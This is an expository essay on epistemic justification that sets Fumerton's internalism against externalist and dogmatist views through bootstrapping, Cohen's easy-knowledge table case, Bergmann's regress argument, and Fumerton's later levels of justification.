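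Fumerton regards this as a strong reason to reject externalism as an account of the justification that interests philosophers. In 1995 he compared externalism with astrology, since nobody who wonders whether astrology is reliable will let an astrologer settle the question by consulting the stars. He concluded that externalists answer the sceptic too easily. When she asks whether she can trust her senses, externalists can tell her only that she is justified in trusting them if they are reliable. She can use her senses to check whether they are reliable, and her answer will again be justified if they are, but she never gets philosophical assurance.

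Briesen distinguishes first-order scepticism, the view that nobody is justified in believing anything about the world, from second-order scepticism, the view that nobody is justified in believing *that* such beliefs are justified. Reliabilists can reject the first without arguing in a circle, because they deny that justification always needs evidence against sceptical possibilities. Briesen concedes that they need circular reasoning to answer the second, but he thinks that answering the first is enough. For Fumerton it is not enough, because someone who wants assurance is asking the second-order question.

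Other externalists accept this circularity. The American philosopher William Alston explored such arguments, and in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) he calls his results mixed but mostly optimistic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he reasons that if people can have justified perceptual beliefs without already being justified in believing that perception is reliable, they can be justified in accepting the premises about the tree and the bus, and can then use them to justify the conclusion. This follows if nothing like clause 2 applies to perception, but a critic can take the absurdity of this result as evidence that something like it does.

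### Easy knowledge for internalists

Vogel originally presented bootstrapping as a problem for externalism. According to Brueckner's *Bootstrapping, evidentialist internalism, and rule circularity* (2013), Stewart Cohen criticized Vogel for failing to see that the problem extends beyond externalism. Cohen argued in 2002 that a theory allows bootstrapping whenever it lets a source justify beliefs for a person who is not already justified in thinking that source reliable. Some internalist theories do this. On Huemer's view, and on James Pryor's *dogmatism*, if a table looks red to someone, that is enough to justify her in believing that it is red, as long as she has no reason to doubt it.

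In *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, McBride (2017) retells one of Cohen's examples, about buying a table. Cohen's son wants a red one and worries that the table in the shop might be white with red lights shining on it. His father reassures him.

1. The table looks red, so it is red.
2. If it is red, it is not a white table under red lights.
3. So it is not a white table under red lights.

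The son should not be impressed, since a white table under red lights would look red too. But if looking red is enough to justify premise 1, and premise 2 is obvious, it is hard to see how a dogmatist can deny that the father is justified in believing 3. Cohen calls this the problem of *easy knowledge*. The bootstrapping version also applies to dogmatists, since a person could compare what she seems to see with what she believes because she seems to see it, and always find a match.

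Silins, who holds that experience can provide basic justification, faces the same difficulty. Fumerton avoids it for inferences because he requires a person to have justification for the link before using it. But this requirement may lead to scepticism about the table. According to Titelbaum, James Van Cleve argued in 2003 that every theory immune to bootstrapping is vulnerable to scepticism. If Van Cleve is right, it may be worth accepting some circularity to avoid scepticism.

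### Bergmann against requirements of awareness

Michael Bergmann argues that Fumerton has not avoided the problem. In *Externalist Responses to Skepticism*, Bergmann begins with a view he calls *Strong Awareness Internalism*. On this view, a person's belief is justified only if she is aware of something that helps justify it, and this awareness involves judging, or conceiving of, that thing as relevant to whether she should hold the belief.

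This leads to a regress. If the awareness is a judgment, it presumably has to be justified, so she must be aware of something that justifies it and judge that *this* is relevant, and so on. Each judgment is more complicated than the last, and nobody can make infinitely many of them. Requiring only that she *could* make the judgments does not help, because she could not make them all. Replacing judging with conceiving does not help either, since she would then need to apply infinitely many concepts of increasing complexity.

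Clause 2 applies only to inferences, so it does not lead to this regress by itself. Fumerton can stop at links and experiences that a person is directly aware of. Bergmann therefore turns to views like Fumerton's, on which only facts directly before a person's mind can justify a belief without inference. He points out that someone can *think* a fact is directly before her mind when it isn't. A demon could make a person completely certain that something looks red to her when nothing does. If a sceptic asks Fumerton how he knows that he is not in this position, he cannot answer that he doesn't seem to be, because he wouldn't seem to be even if he were.

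Bergmann concludes that the complaints against externalists apply equally to Fumerton. Fumerton too can say only that *if* a person is acquainted with her pain, she is justified in believing that she has it. And a person could use acquaintance to build a track record for acquaintance itself: "I am in pain, and I am acquainted with my pain. I am thinking of lunch, and I am acquainted with that thought. So acquaintance is a source of true beliefs."

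The encyclopedia entry gives Fumerton's reply that this reasoning does not seem implausibly easy, or seems much less so than Roxanne's. There is some reason for the difference. When Roxanne looks at the gauge, everything she is aware of would be the same if the gauge were broken. When a person is acquainted with a pain, the pain itself is part of what she is aware of, and without it her state of mind would be different. Bergmann can reply that she might not notice the difference. That is true, but failing to notice when one lacks something does not show that one never has it. An externalist can make the same point about reliability, but a person could not be aware of reliability just by having it.

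Bergmann also defends circular arguments directly. He notes that not even God could know that his ways of knowing are reliable without using them, and he cites Ernest Sosa, who compares seeking such knowledge to searching for a saint who blesses all and only those who do not bless themselves. It makes little sense to regret lacking something that nobody could have. Bergmann then distinguishes good cases of circular reasoning from bad ones. A person who seriously doubts a source can't use it to remove her doubts, but someone who only considers the possibility that it is unreliable can still learn that it is reliable from a circular argument.

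This seems reasonable for perception, but applied to Roxanne, it would have the odd result that she is better placed for having thought less about her gauge. If she had seriously wondered whether it worked and suspended judgment, a month of readings would not help her, but if the question had never troubled her, the same readings could justify her in believing that it works. Bergmann does not discuss the gauge, and could say that gauges, unlike basic faculties, need independent checks, but he would then need to explain the difference without relying on awareness.

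Bergmann's most effective point is about why internalists reject externalism. They do so largely because it leaves a person with no assurance that her beliefs are well founded. If they require her to judge that her beliefs are well founded, they face the regress. If they require only an awareness that involves no such judgment, they have to admit that a person can be justified without taking anything she is aware of to be a reason. Bergmann thinks this undermines their main complaint against externalism. Fumerton can answer that acquaintance with a fact gives assurance without a judgment about it, but whether this answer works depends again on what acquaintance is.

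### Ideal and lesser justification

Fumerton's more recent work accommodates some of what externalists want. In *Recognizing Levels of Justification* (2019), Fumerton starts from Sosa's distinction between *animal* knowledge and *reflective* knowledge, which includes some understanding of how one knows. He explores extending the distinction to justification and asks how we should define the levels. We could begin with a basic, undemanding kind of justification and add conditions to get more sophisticated kinds, or begin with ideal justification and remove conditions to get lesser kinds. In his 2022 book, Fumerton argues that distinguishing ideal from less than ideal justification lets us combine the insights of rival versions of foundationalism.

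Suppose the basic kind of justification is Goldman's, and better kinds build on it. Roxanne has the basic kind because the gauge works and she reads it correctly. She would have a better kind if she knew that manufacturers test their gauges, and a better one still if she understood how this knowledge supported her conclusion. A driver whose gauge is broken lacks even the basic kind, although she may feel just as sure. On this approach, the child who hears the key has basic justification, and adults can have the better kinds as well.

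This approach has trouble with a case from Keith Lehrer and Cohen, in which someone has the same experiences and habits of reasoning as an ordinary person, but a demon makes almost all her beliefs false. Her perception is unreliable, so she lacks the basic kind of justification to which the higher conditions are added. Yet she seems as justified as anyone. In 1988 Goldman himself suggested that such a person has "weak" justification, because nobody can blame her for her beliefs, but not "strong" justification, which requires reliability. Critics reply that she is more than blameless, since she also reasons well from her experiences, unlike someone who faithfully follows terrible rules.

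An ideally justified driver would be directly aware of her evidence and of the fact that it makes a full tank probable. We could weaken this standard by requiring a justified belief about this connection instead of direct awareness of it. We could then drop the belief and require only that her evidence support her conclusion, which is close to Fumerton's early definition D2. The boy in the burgled house would be justified by this last standard. So would the demon's victim, if her experiences make her beliefs probable in Keynes's sense.

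Roxanne is harder to place. If making probable is a relation between propositions, "the gauge reads full" alone supports "the tank is full" little more than a short life line supports an early death. She lacks the premise that would connect them, so she doesn't have even the lesser justification that the boy has. The only thing in her favour is that the gauge works. Reliability is not one of the ideal conditions, so we cannot reach it by removing some of them. If we also remove the need for support, we are left with a belief caused by another justified belief, which a driver with a broken gauge also has. An externalist will say that Fumerton has left out reliability, which is what distinguishes the two drivers.

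The approaches therefore lead to different verdicts about Roxanne, and the choice between them is not merely verbal. The compromise does settle part of the original dispute. Fumerton no longer has to say that children have no justification for anything they infer, and an externalist can now accept that a person who sees why her evidence supports her conclusion has something Roxanne lacks. The compromise also removes one reason for rejecting clause 2, since the clause can describe the ideal even if most people's beliefs fall short of it.

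But the two sides can still disagree about which kind of justification matters. Goldman wanted an account of the ordinary notion of justification, closely related to knowledge. Externalists will say that their kind is enough for this and that assurance is desirable but unnecessary. Fumerton will say that a person who asks whether she is justified wants assurance, and that the lesser kinds count as justification only because they resemble the kind that provides it.

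This last claim is difficult for him, because he doubts that he has ever been acquainted with the relation of making probable where evidence does not entail a conclusion. If nobody has, ideal justification for such conclusions may never occur, in which case every justified belief about petrol, breakfast or burglars has a lesser kind. An unmet ideal can still be useful, as a frictionless surface is in physics, but physicists can measure how much friction a real surface has. Fumerton would need to explain how close a person's justification is to the ideal when she cannot see the connection, and why being closer makes her belief more worthy of trust. If he appealed to the fact that such beliefs are usually true, he would be giving the externalist's answer.
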